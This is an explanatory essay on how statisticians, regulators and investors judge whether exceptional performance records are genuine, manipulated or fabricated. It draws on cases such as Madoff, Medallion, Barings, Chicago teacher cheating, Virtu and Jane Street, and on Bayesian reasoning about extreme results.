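A manager can raise a Sharpe ratio without any skill by selling options that pay out only in a crash. The fund collects money every month and looks safe until the crash comes. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) worked out the best way of doing this in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*. They cite Conrad Seghers, whose Dallas firm boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. Part of that success appears to have come from selling puts on American stock indexes. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of the investors, lost nearly $43 million.

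The same paper shows how little real ability can raise the ratio. It describes a hypothetical analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the next year, buys those and bets against the rest. With prices from 1981 to 1999, the strategy gained about 64% a year in a typical industry and never lost money. Yet a fund that divided its capital equally among the industries would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because its exceptionally good years would have made its returns more variable, which lowers the ratio. Madoff's ratio on yearly returns from 1993 to 1999 was about 8. A seller of crash insurance could have matched that as long as no crash came, but it is hard to see how a stock picker could have.

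The same four economists, Goetzmann, Spiegel, Ingersoll and Welch (2007), went on to derive a score that a manager without information cannot expect to improve by such tricks. They call it the manipulation-proof performance measure:

Θ = [1 ÷ ((1 − ρ) × Δt)] × ln[(1 ÷ T) × Σ ((1 + rₜ) ÷ (1 + fₜ))^(1 − ρ)]

Here rₜ is the fund's return in month t, fₜ is the return on a safe investment, T is the number of months and Δt is the length of a month in years, or 1/12. The number ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk and is usually set between 2 and 4.

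The calculation divides the fund's growth each month by the growth of the safe investment, raises the result to a negative power, which gives bad months more weight than good ones, and averages over all months. The logarithm and the first fraction then convert the average into a yearly percentage. A fund that beats the safe rate by 0.5 percentage points every month scores about 6%, and a fund with the same average and more volatility scores less. If the fund loses everything in one month, the score is minus infinity, so years of option premiums can't make up for that loss.

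Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives an approximation that amounts to the following:

Θ ≈ yearly return above the safe rate − (ρ ÷ 2) × yearly variance

Bernard and Boyle's figures for December 1990 to October 2008 imply that the S&P 500 beat Treasury bills by about 5.2 percentage points a year, while Fairfield Sentry beat them by about 6.05. The variance of returns (the square of the standard deviation) was 2.04% for the S&P 500 and 0.06% for Fairfield Sentry.

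| Risk aversion (ρ) | Score of the S&P 500 | Score of Fairfield Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 5.9% |

*Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* also reports, using the full formula, that Fairfield Sentry was worth about 6% a year above the safe rate to every investor, however cautious. Madoff scored so well because the measure is designed to catch managers who trade real money but hide the risks. It treats the reported returns as true, and his had almost no volatility to penalize.

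Stephen Brown and colleagues turned this oddity into a warning sign in 2010. Their "doubt ratio" estimates how much an investor would have to dislike risk before the fund's score fell to zero and Treasury bills became equally attractive:

Doubt ratio = Θ(2) ÷ (Θ(2) − Θ(3)) + 2 ≈ 2 × yearly return above the safe rate ÷ yearly variance

The ratio is about 5 for the S&P 500 and about 200 for Fairfield Sentry. Rácz notes that estimates of people's actual risk aversion usually fall between 0.2 and 10. An investor would therefore have to be far more risk-averse than most people to turn Madoff down.

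Brown and colleagues found that 34 of 1,710 funds (2%) had doubt ratios above 150. Five other statistical tests also raised suspicions about 27 of the 34. This agreement is only mild support for the doubt ratio, because all the tests used the same returns and nobody had shown that the 34 funds were dishonest.

The doubt ratio also equals twice the square of the Sharpe ratio divided by the return above the safe rate. So if two funds have the same Sharpe ratio, the one that earns less looks more doubtful. This makes sense because a manager with very steady profits can borrow to enlarge them, as Renaissance did, so it is odd for one to settle for 6 points above Treasury bills.

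The formula also means that investors who chase high Sharpe ratios will tend to pick doubtful funds. González, Papageorgiou and Skinner (2016) found in *Persistent Doubt* that the top fifth of funds by Sharpe ratio kept outperforming average funds but also had persistently doubtful performance. When they ranked funds by a version of the manipulation-proof measure instead, the top funds' advantage was smaller and less persistent.

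### How often the screens are right

A proper test of a screen needs a list of known offenders. Bollen and Pool (2012) compiled one from SEC cases and investor lawsuits in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*. Luce (2010) reports in *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* that an earlier version of the study covered 8,770 current and defunct funds from 1994 to 2008, including 195 "problem" funds. Bollen and Pool separated false reporting from offenses such as insider trading, which don't necessarily distort reported returns.

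Researchers checked each fund for serial correlation, a shortage of small losses and returns that no market benchmark could explain. They also looked for signs of made-up numbers. Vanderbilt University's *How to catch a hedge fund cheater* (2011) lists some of these: too many returns of exactly zero, too few distinct values and long runs of identical figures. The researchers also checked whether the last digits of the returns were spread evenly from 0 to 9, as they should be. Repeated returns were the most common warning sign among the problem funds.

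Bilney (2013), in a digest with the same title for the CFA Institute, explains how Bollen and Pool set the triggers. For example, a fund fails the test for losing months if its number of losses had less than a 10% chance of occurring. By design, about a tenth of honest funds fail such a test. An honest fund facing eight unrelated tests of this kind would have a 57% chance of failing at least one, so a single failure means very little. Bollen and Pool therefore combined the tests into one risk score.

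| Screen | Offenders marked | Other cases marked |
|---|---|---|
| Returns unrelated to any benchmark | 51% of funds with reporting violations | 23% of funds without known problems |
| Bollen and Pool's combined score | almost 50% of funds with reporting violations | 10% of funds without known problems |
| Dimmock and Gerken's regulatory disclosures | 29% of fraud cases | about 5% of firms |

The combined score is informative, since offenders were about five times as likely as other funds to get a high one. But "a reliable predictor of the risk of fraud", as Bollen called suspicious return patterns when commenting on a suspected fraud in Japan, is too strong a description (Vanderbilt University, *Do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud*, 2012). The score missed half of the offenders and flagged one-tenth of the 8,575 funds without known problems, which is more than 850 funds.

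The true error rates could be better or worse. Some of the 850 may have been frauds that nobody had caught, which would make the false positive rate look too high. But if regulators and investors tend to look into funds with strange returns, the known frauds will include too many of the kind the test can detect. Dishonest managers can also read the research and report a few more losses to avoid detection.

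The third row of the table does not involve returns. Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, used the forms that investment advisers must file with the SEC, which disclose past legal and regulatory violations, conflicts of interest and monitoring arrangements. Their model used these forms to rank firms by risk. Staying away from the riskiest one in 20 would have spared an investor 29% of the frauds and more than 40% of the losses. The investor would have given up little, because Dimmock and Gerken found no sign that risky firms compensated investors with better performance or lower fees.

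Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) found that fraud by a whole firm, like Madoff's, was harder to predict than fraud by rogue employees. Madoff also did not register as an investment adviser until 2006, so for most of the fraud there was no registration form to examine.

Another screen checks whether a fund has changed its past returns. Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2011) compared copies of hedge fund data from different dates and found that some funds had done so. On average, those funds later performed significantly worse than the rest. Some revisions may have corrected honest mistakes, but an investor can run this check without any theory of what the returns should look like.

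None of these samples is a good guide to the best honest funds, because hedge funds choose whether to report to the commercial databases. *The hedge fund industry is bigger and has performed better than you think* (2020), a paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found that funds reporting only to regulators earned significantly more than those in the public databases. A fund with excellent results that doesn't want new clients has little reason to advertise itself in a database. Bollen and Pool's 10% is therefore the false positive rate for funds that mostly wanted investors, and the rate for funds like Medallion could be much higher.

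### How an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one

The screens so far look for invented or altered numbers. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) raises a different problem, that a manager with no skill can produce an excellent record from real, correctly reported profits. The paper calls this argument "performance-mimicking".

Suppose a fund has $100 million, and its manager sells a contract that pays $110 million if some unlikely event happens during the year. The chance of the event is 1 in 11, so a fair price for the contract is $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, just enough to cover the payout. (The example leaves out interest, which the fund earns in either case.) The fund has a 10 in 11 chance of beating the safe rate by 10% and a 1 in 11 chance of losing everything.

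The bet is fair, because 1.1 × (1 ÷ 1.1) = 1, so on average the investors gain nothing even before they pay any fees. The chance of surviving ten years in a row is:

(1 ÷ 1.1)¹⁰ = about 39%

If 1,000 managers tried this, about 386 would finish the decade with a perfect record. Each would have beaten the safe rate by exactly 10% every year and could have collected a performance fee each time. Their Sharpe ratios would be infinite because their returns above the safe rate never varied. Even the manipulation-proof measure would give them a high score, since it can penalize a total loss only after the loss has happened. An infinite doubt ratio would expose them, but they could avoid it by adding some harmless variation to their returns.

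The trick works for almost any record. To copy a month in which a skilled manager beat the safe rate by 3%, the imitator makes a fair bet that wins 3% with probability 1 ÷ 1.03. If the skilled manager's fund has grown k times as much as a safe investment and has had few losses, the imitator's chance of copying its whole history is close to 1 ÷ k.

Foster and Young found that none of the usual remedies, such as delaying bonuses and making managers invest their own money, fully works. A fair bet costs managers nothing on average, even when their own savings are at stake, and they still collect fees. In the published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), they conclude that no payment scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers "solely on the basis of their returns histories". Reforms would help only if investors could also see the manager's positions and strategy.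 For example, an investor who saw the $110 million contract would understand the record at once.

Of the three explanations, an imitator fits the one in which the returns are real but come from undisclosed means, in this case a hidden risk of ruin. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Foster and Young write that secrecy, borrowed money and derivatives make hedge funds especially prone to this problem. Medallion was secretive and used both borrowed money and derivatives.

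A partial answer is that a large enough gain is too unlikely to be luck, because a fair bet can multiply money k times with a probability of at most 1 ÷ k. Young (2011) helped to build the compound alpha test of skill on this principle. The test makes no assumptions about how returns are distributed, so a manager cannot game it by selling options. *A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns* describes a related test that corrects for crashes that have not happened yet and is almost as powerful as ordinary tests at strict significance levels.

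### The same tests on Medallion

Medallion's public record consists mostly of yearly returns. The monthly figures that would settle the matter are private, so nobody outside Renaissance and its investors can check them for serial correlation, repeated values or suspicious last digits. Rough estimates are possible for some of the other tests.

Medallion had three losing months out of 120 in its second decade, each with a loss of less than 1%. If its monthly returns followed a bell curve, about 16 months would have had gains of up to one standard deviation. The bias ratio would then be 16 ÷ (1 + 3), or 4, which is higher than most funds' ratios but below Madoff's. The ratio would be high simply because Medallion seldom lost money.

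The doubt ratio clearly separates the two funds when calculated from yearly returns. It is about 13 for Medallion before fees and 18 after fees, and about 1,200 for Madoff from 1993 to 1999. But Medallion's ratio is low because its returns differed greatly between its good years and its extraordinary ones.

Using monthly returns could change the result. A return of 39% a year is about 2.8% a month. If the monthly standard deviation in the second decade was half that, about 1.4%, as a bell curve with so few losses would imply, the doubt ratio would be about 250, higher than Fairfield Sentry's. With a standard deviation of 2% a month, it would be about 125. The published figures don't show whether Medallion's ratio would have been above or below Brown's threshold of 150.

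Medallion would probably have failed the test that flags returns unrelated to any benchmark, since Cornell found no known risk factor that explained the fund's returns. About a quarter of the funds without known problems also failed this test.

After Madoff's arrest, the SEC began to screen hedge funds for "aberrational" performance. Its head of enforcement, Robert Khuzami, told Congress that it would look at any fund that steadily beat market indexes by 3%, according to Marcum's *What's an Honest Hedge Fund Manager to do*. That rule would have flagged Medallion, which beat the indexes by far more than 3%, but missed Madoff. Fairfield Sentry returned an average of 10.59% a year from 1990 to 2008, compared with 9.64% for the S&P 500. The SEC later switched to looking for performance that seemed inconsistent with a fund's strategy or other benchmarks. That rule would have caught Madoff, but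 applying it requires knowing the fund's strategy as well as its returns.

The compound alpha test reverses the usual verdict on the two funds. Over almost 18 years, money in Fairfield Sentry grew about three times as much as money in Treasury bills. A manager with no skill who made only fair bets would have had up to a one-in-three chance of doing the same. Forray notes that the returns were net of a 1% management fee and a 20% performance fee. Adding the fees back raises the multiple to a little over five and lowers the chance to about one in five. Even if the returns had been real, they would not have proved that Madoff had any skill.

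Medallion's returns before fees would have turned $100 into $398.7 million over 31 years. A safe investment at 3% a year would have turned it into about $250. Medallion's final sum is 1.6 million times larger, so the chance of reaching it through fair bets is at most one in 1.6 million. There were nearly 10,000 hedge funds when Foster and Young wrote, and even if all of them had been making such bets for 31 years, the chance that any would have done as well is no more than about one in 160.

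The size of Medallion's returns made them hard to believe, but it also rules out luck. The returns could still have been invented, because a dishonest manager can report a gain of 66% as easily as one of 15%. The test would give the same result if Renaissance had made up every figure.

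## What happened when other exceptional records were checked?

Madoff and Medallion are famous because of how their stories turned out, so they can't show how often suspicion of an exceptional record is right. To measure that, someone has to sort a set of records into suspicious and unsuspicious, then check them all in the same way. The Chicago public schools ran a check like this in 2002. The finance cases of Barings, Virtu Financial and Jane Street are also single stories chosen in hindsight, useful mainly for showing which evidence could settle whether suspicion is justified.

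### How to spot a cheating teacher

In Chicago, scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills helped determine which schools went on probation and which children had to attend summer school. Some teachers and administrators raised the scores by giving children the answers or changing the children's answers afterward. A sudden jump in a class's scores could therefore be the result of excellent teaching or cheating.

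The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, combined two kinds of evidence to tell these apart. A class that cheats should show a large gain one year and a small gain or a fall the next, because children keep what they have learned but not the answers that someone else supplied. Its answer sheets should also contain patterns that children rarely produce by themselves. To find those patterns, Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each child was to give each possible answer, based on earlier scores and family background. They then looked for four things:

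- a block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was very unlikely to arise by chance
- answers that agreed too closely across the whole class
- a few questions on which the class agreed far more than on the rest
- children who missed easy questions but got hard ones right, compared with others who had the same total score

They ranked all classes in the same grade and subject on each measure and combined the ranks:

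Suspicion score = (rank 1)² + (rank 2)² + (rank 3)² + (rank 4)²

Squaring gives more weight to extreme results. Among 100 classes, ranks of 95, 95, 45 and 45 give a score of 22,100, while four ranks of 70 give 19,600, although both sets average 70.

For roughly the least suspicious 90% of classes, this score was almost unrelated to sharp rises and falls in test results. Among the most suspicious classes, such swings were much more common. Jacob and Levitt concluded that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

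### The 2002 retest

Arne Duncan, who ran the Chicago schools, read this work and invited the two economists to help choose classrooms for a second test. The school system already retested about 100 classrooms a year and had recently been choosing those with the largest gains. But Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in a decade in which a retest had led to disciplinary action (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002).

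The budget allowed for no more than 120 classrooms, and Jacob and Levitt believed that about 200 of the city's nearly 7,000 cheated each year. That made the base rate, the share of all comparable cases that involve the wrongdoing, about 3%. A random sample of 120 would have contained three or four cheating classrooms.

The selection had to rely on that spring's gains and answer sheets because the following year's scores didn't exist yet. Jacob and Levitt grouped the classrooms and expected scores to fall sharply wherever the answers looked suspicious, even if the gains were ordinary, since a bad teacher might be cheating to hide how little the children had learned. They expected little change in classrooms with large gains and normal answers, which they called "good teachers", or in classrooms picked at random. Four more classrooms joined the list because of anonymous tips.

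Specially trained staff gave the retest three to four weeks after the original, using a different version of the exam and guarding the answer sheets closely. They told the children that the result would not count, so scores might have dropped because the children tried less hard. The score changes in the good-teacher and randomly chosen classrooms show how large that effect was.

The table gives the results in the test's own units. A typical child gains about 15 of these in a school year.

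| Group | Classrooms | Original gain, reading | Change on retest, reading | Original gain, math | Change on retest, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | no retest | no retest |
| Large gains, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
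| Random (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The math results are the best test of whether a second check can separate excellent records from false ones, because the suspicious classrooms and the good-teacher classrooms had originally gained almost the same amount, 30.0 and 28.8 points. An official who saw only those gains could not have told the two groups apart. On the retest, the suspicious classrooms lost more than a third of their gain, while the good-teacher classrooms lost about a ninth.

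In reading, no good-teacher classroom's score fell by more than seven points, while more than 80% of the classrooms with large gains and suspicious answers had larger falls. The suspicious group's remaining gain was 12.6 points, below the city's average of 14.3, so its reading results no longer looked exceptional.

In math, however, the same group kept a gain of 19.3 points, above the city's average of 16.9. This was partly because the math exam had three sections, and classes suspected of cheating on one of them retook all three. Jacob and Levitt also blame their own selection method. Because it used large gains as a sign of cheating, the honest classrooms it wrongly picked out were likely to be ones where the children really had learned a lot. Any screen that counts good results as evidence of fraud will likewise tend to flag the best honest performers.

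The opposite mistake is to overlook classrooms with ordinary gains. These classrooms had a reading gain of 16.6 points, only slightly above average, so nobody would have had a reason to check them without the suspicious answers. After the retest, the gain was 7.8 points, about half a year's progress. The old policy of retesting the largest gains would have missed these classes, whose children were probably the worst served of all.

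Jacob and Levitt also used the retest to see which answer patterns had predicted a fall in scores. Children getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was by far the best predictor. Classrooms in the most extreme 1% on that measure lost about 10 points more than others. Identical blocks of answers predicted a loss of only about three points, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero, even though they look like strong evidence of cheating.

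The experiment was not perfectly controlled. School officials made the final choice from the economists' list and avoided retesting many classes in one school, and a few principals and parents refused to take part. Only 17 good-teacher classrooms took the retest. The experiment also could not show what caused the real gains in those classrooms. The children might have had a bad teacher the year before, which would have made an ordinary year look impressive, or they might have practiced heavily for this particular exam, which would have helped them on both the original test and the retest.

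Scores in 29 classrooms fell by an average of more than a year's progress, and the school system then visited the schools and studied erasure marks. The city eventually fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. A collapse in scores shows that something was wrong but not who changed the answers, so the small number of firings doesn't mean that the other classrooms were honest.

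The retest worked because children can take a second exam a few weeks later and should still know the material. An investor can't ask a fund manager to earn last year's profits again. The closest equivalent for a trading record is to compare the reported profits with the money and positions that should exist if those profits are real.

### Nick Leeson's profits at Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank, was more than 230 years old when it collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson, the general manager and head trader of its futures business in Singapore, was allowed to trade only for clients and in a form of arbitrage the bank called "switching". The same futures contract on Japan's Nikkei 225 share index traded in both Singapore and Osaka. When the prices differed, Leeson was supposed to buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one, and close both positions when the gap narrowed.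 A fall in the index would then cost him money on one exchange and make him about the same amount on the other.

In reality he was making large one-way bets and losing. He hid them in an account numbered 88888, which he had arranged to leave out of the daily reports to London. *Not Just One Man*, a teaching case that draws on the official inquiry, compares what Barings believed with what had happened.

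| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result | Hidden loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, until the collapse | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |

Leeson faked his profits by trading with himself. On January 20, 1995, account 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts on the Singapore exchange from one of the bank's arbitrage accounts, at a price of 18,950. The bank's books showed an average price of 19,019. Each contract was worth 500 yen per index point, so the extra 69 points gave the arbitrage account a false profit of about 240 million yen and added the same amount to the losses in 88888.

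Managers in London saw Leeson as a star. His bosses proposed a $720,000 bonus for 1994, and the bank's chairman, Peter Baring, later told the inquiry that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that managers at one point acknowledged that the arbitrage was producing over 60% of the revenue of the bank's worldwide derivatives business.

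Those profits should have worried them. Anyone could trade on the two exchanges, and larger rivals with more capital would have competed away a nearly riskless gain. Two of Leeson's superiors believed that Barings had an advantage because its offices communicated well and handled a large flow of client orders. Madoff's investors had explained his returns in much the same way. The Board of Banking Supervision's official inquiry concluded that managers should have viewed the profits as "abnormal and questionable", according to chancellor Kenneth Clarke's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1995).

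The cash gave stronger evidence than the profits. A futures exchange requires traders to deposit margin, money that covers their possible losses, and to add more when a position loses value. Leeson's office asked London for margin money every day. London received data on the clients' positions and could calculate how much margin those needed. It also knew what arbitrage positions Leeson claimed to hold. The reconciliation that would have exposed him was simple:

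Money sent to Singapore − margin for clients' positions − margin for the bank's reported positions = unexplained money

If Leeson's reports had been true, the unreconciled amount would have been close to zero. Gleeson (1995), in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*, quotes a confidential report for the bank's administrators that put it at £22 million at the end of 1993, £120 million a year later and £306 million on February 24, 1995. The first figure nearly matches the £23 million Leeson had lost by then. A proper reconciliation at the end of 1993 would have given Barings a good chance of finding the losses while it could easily afford them.

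Nobody completed such a check. The inquiry, as quoted in The Independent, found that London had sent the money partly based on unsupported requests "for which there was no reconciliation to underlying records". Managers generally assumed that they were lending to clients, but never asked why the bank had apparently lent clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million.

Several people in London had noticed that something was wrong. From November 1994 the margin requests were usually for round sums, split equally between the clients' positions and the bank's own. The inquiry thought it "beyond all possibility" that two unrelated sets of positions would need the same margin on most days. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, noticed the pattern but put it down to poor bookkeeping. Managers finally agreed around the end of 1994 that someone must reconcile the client loans, and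 they gave the job to the regional operations director and Leeson.

Leeson could control the evidence because he ran both the trading desk and the back office, the department that records and settles trades. Internal auditors had warned in August 1994 that this was "an excessive concentration of powers". On January 11, 1995, the Singapore exchange sent a letter complaining of a margin shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888. The operations director let Leeson draft the reply, much as SEC examiners relied on Madoff to answer their questions about him.

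Outsiders could see half of Leeson's supposed arbitrage, because the Osaka exchange published its members' positions every week. Rival traders noticed how large Barings' positions were, but many assumed that the bank had offsetting ones in Singapore. Barings' managers assumed the same, although they could have checked. On February 24 they thought the arbitrage account was short 30,112 contracts in Singapore, so it would gain if the index fell. Excluding the trades Leeson had made with himself, it was long 21,928. Including the cost of closing his positions, the losses came to £927 million, well over twice the capital Barings had recorded.

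### Virtu's one losing day

When Virtu Financial, a New York trading firm, applied in March 2014 to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days from the start of 2009 to the end of 2013. An amended filing, Virtu Financial's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), adds the first two months of 2014 and reports one losing day in 1,278.

By the tests used for hedge funds, Virtu's record is far stranger than Madoff's. The filing's chart of daily results implies an average trading income of about $1.5 million a day and a standard deviation of about $0.5 million, so the ratio of the two is about 3 for a single day. If the days were independent, the ratio for a year of 252 trading days would be 3 × √252, or about 48, compared with the 3.4 that MAR/Hedge found for Madoff. Virtu's figure is higher partly because it uses income before salaries and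 most other running costs, but deducting those costs would still leave it far above Madoff's.

Virtu also disclosed a mechanism that could produce such steadiness. It is a market maker, as Madoff's legitimate business was. In the first quarter of 2014 it made about 3.2 million trades a day, and 49.6% of them were not profitable. Its average daily trading income in 2013 was $1.645 million, or roughly 50 cents a trade. The firm tries to hedge each position at once, so a fall in the market costs it little, and it spreads its trades over thousands of securities and many countries. Averaging small gains over many trades could also explain Medallion's steady returns, though Virtu holds its positions for much less time and takes much less risk on each trade.

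Virtu made at least $500,000 on every day but one, so its single loss was an anomaly rather than the low end of its usual results. The Wall Street Journal wrote in a headline, reproduced in *Insights Into High Frequency Trading From The Virtu Initial Public Offering* (2014), that by the odds the loss "Shouldn't Have Happened at All". According to a Bloomberg article quoted in *Virtu Never Loses (Well, Almost Never)*, the firm had missed a special dividend on a stock, which threw off its model and cost it at least a million dollars.

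According to Fortune (2015), critics took Virtu's single losing day as a sign that high-speed traders have unfair advantages. In terms of the three explanations, they suspected that Virtu made real profits at other investors' expense, not that it invented them. Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys*, which attacked high-speed trading, came out just as the firm was preparing to sell its shares, and Virtu postponed the sale.

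Official questions were also about conduct and disclosure. Virtu reported in its filing that US derivatives regulators were looking into its trading practices. SEC staff, who review such filings, asked for the basis of its claims to have leading technology and wanted its risks to be as prominent as its strengths, according to a reply from Virtu's lawyers, Paul, Weiss (2014). Neither inquiry amounts to a finding that Virtu's advantage was fair. But Virtu traded on public exchanges that kept their own records, so inventing income would have been much harder for it than for Madoff.

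Virtu has two controls that do the opposite of what Barings did. Its system continuously checks the firm's trade records against those of the exchanges. It also freezes any strategy whose revenue goes outside preset limits and alerts managers. Virtu accepts that this may cost it profits when markets are very volatile. Barings' managers responded to unexpectedly high profits from a low-risk strategy by sending more money.

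### Jane Street in India

Jane Street, another New York trading firm, made very large profits from Indian stock index options, and nobody seriously disputes that those profits were real. According to The Tribune, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) began looking into the firm after media reports in April 2024 about legal disputes over its strategies in India.

On July 3, 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued an interim order accusing four Jane Street entities of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. According to Kansal (2025), a lawyer writing for Oxford's law faculty, SEBI alleged that the firm distorted the index on 18 options expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025 to benefit much larger options positions. SEBI barred the firm from the Indian securities market and ordered it to deposit ₹48.44 billion (about $554 million) in alleged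 unlawful gains.

The order's main example is trading on January 17, 2024. SEBI alleges that Jane Street bought more than ₹4,370 crore of shares in the index and related futures in the first half of the session. Buying on that scale can raise the index, which lowers the price of options that pay out when it falls. A trader who buys enough of those options and then sells the shares can make far more on the options as the index drops back than the small amount lost on the shares.

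National Herald reports that SEBI also alleges the firm used an Indian entity to get around restrictions on foreign investors. Jane Street disputed the order's findings, according to Moneylife's *Jane Street Accused of Massively Rigging India's Derivatives Market* (2025).

Exchange records can show what Jane Street traded and when, but they can't by themselves establish manipulation, because legitimate arbitrage can produce a similar pattern. When options imply a different value for the index than share prices do, a trader can profit by taking opposite positions in shares and options and closing them when the prices converge. To distinguish this from manipulation, an investigator has to check whether the two positions were similar in size, whether the share purchases made sense on their own, and how much those purchases moved the index.

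The amount at issue is also smaller than some coverage suggested. Value Research wrote that SEBI had accused the firm of making roughly ₹43,000 crore by gaming the options market. SEBI impounded about a ninth of that as unlawful gains. Even if every allegation in the order is correct, the rest of the profit did not necessarily come from manipulation.

SEBI said in its *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (July 21, 2025) that most of the restrictions would lapse once Jane Street had put the money in escrow, though the firm would still have to refrain from manipulative trading. Whether it had manipulated the market remained unresolved, because an interim order sets out a regulator's case before a final ruling.

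## When does a better result make concealment more likely?

Leeson, Virtu and Jane Street all reported exceptional profits, but the explanations were different. An observer who sees only the profits has to ask how common each explanation is and how well each one accounts for the result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two answers:

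Odds of fraud after the evidence = odds of fraud before it × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.

### A screen followed by an outside record

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 fund in 100 reports fabricated returns, and that a statistical screen flags half of the frauds and 5% of the honest funds. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.50 ÷ 0.05, or 10, so a flag raises the odds of fraud from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. Among 10,000 funds, the screen flags 50 of the 100 frauds and 495 of the 9,900 honest funds, so most flagged funds are honest.

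An investigator then looks for the flagged fund's trades in an outside record, such as a securities depository's. Assume the trades are missing for 95% of frauds and 0.1% of honest funds.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of the latest evidence | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1% |
| The screen flags the fund | 10 | about 9% |
| Flagged, and the trades are missing | 950 | about 99% |
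| Flagged, and the trades are there | 0.05 | about 0.5% |

The outside record provides most of the evidence. If the investigator had picked a fund at random and found its trades missing from that record, the probability of fraud would already be 91%. The screen mainly helps by cutting the number of funds to check from 10,000 to 545, but it misses half of the frauds.

The 99% depends heavily on the assumption that honest funds' trades are almost never missing. If they were missing 5% of the time, perhaps because many honest funds traded abroad, the likelihood ratio would be 19 and the probability of fraud 66%. Madoff gave the SEC this kind of innocent explanation when he said he traded in Europe. The 9% for screens is also a little high, since the error rates Bollen and Pool measured would make it about 5%.

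### Why the tails matter

A screen gives a yes or a no, but a record can be more or less exceptional. A second illustrative model shows how suspicion should change as a result gets better. Let honest results follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let fabricated results make up 1% of the total and follow a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 5, because people who invent results can go far beyond what honest funds achieve. For a result of x, the likelihood ratio is the height of the fabricated curve divided by the height of the honest one:

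Likelihood ratio = 0.2 × e^(0.48 × x²)

A result of 2 has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises the probability that it is fabricated only from 1% to 1.4%. A result of 4 has a likelihood ratio of 433, which raises the probability from 1% to 81%. Honest funds reach 4 so rarely that most results at that level come from a small group of fabricators.

This conclusion depends on the tails, or far ends, of the two curves. Suppose some honest funds are also extraordinary, and their results also have a standard deviation of 5.

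| Result | Probability of fabrication with no genuine outliers | With 1% genuine outliers | With 20% genuine outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 13% | 12% | 4% |
| 4 | 81% | 45% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 50% | 5% |

When the model includes genuine outliers, the probability of fabrication stops rising once results exceed about 4. Beyond that point, ordinary funds hardly affect the probability, so it settles at the fabricators' share of the unusual funds, which is 1 in 2 or 1 in 21.

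If genuine outliers are spread even more widely than fabricated results, a better result eventually makes fabrication less likely. When each group makes up 1% of cases and the genuine outliers have a standard deviation of 6, the probability of fabrication peaks at about 51% near a result of 5, then falls to 39% at 10 and 9% at 20. If their standard deviation is 4 instead, the probability keeps rising, to 71% at 10 and 99% at 20.

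The shape of the curve for ordinary honest results matters too. Financial returns have heavy tails, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) mention in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper about training AI systems, so extreme values are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve. If honest results follow a common heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with four degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1), the 81% falls to 21% even without a separate group of outliers.

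The model also errs in the other direction by treating a result of −4 as just as suspicious as one of +4, although hardly anyone would invent a disastrous loss. If all the fabricated results are positive, the 81% rises to 90%.

An investor has no good way of finding out how many genuine outliers exist, since public databases miss some of the best honest funds.

### What statisticians know about extreme observations

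Statisticians were working on this problem in the 1970s. A. P. Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 studied what to believe when an observation lies very far from what anyone expected. Applied to a fund, their approach splits the reported result into two parts:

Reported result = genuine performance + error

The error includes luck, mistakes and invention. Dawid worked out conditions under which a Bayesian estimate ignores an observation that is extreme enough, and O'Hagan found conditions that are easier to check. Roughly, an extreme result is probably due to whichever part has the heavier tails.

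The table shows this for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and for a Cauchy curve. The Cauchy curve's tails are so heavy that doubling a large value only halves the chance of exceeding it.

| Genuine performance | Error | Estimated genuine performance if the report is 10 | If the report is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | 5 | 10 |
| Bell curve | Cauchy | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |
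| Cauchy | Bell curve | about 9.8 | about 19.9 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, doubling the reported result halves the estimate of genuine performance. In the third row, an investor should believe almost all of what the fund reports.

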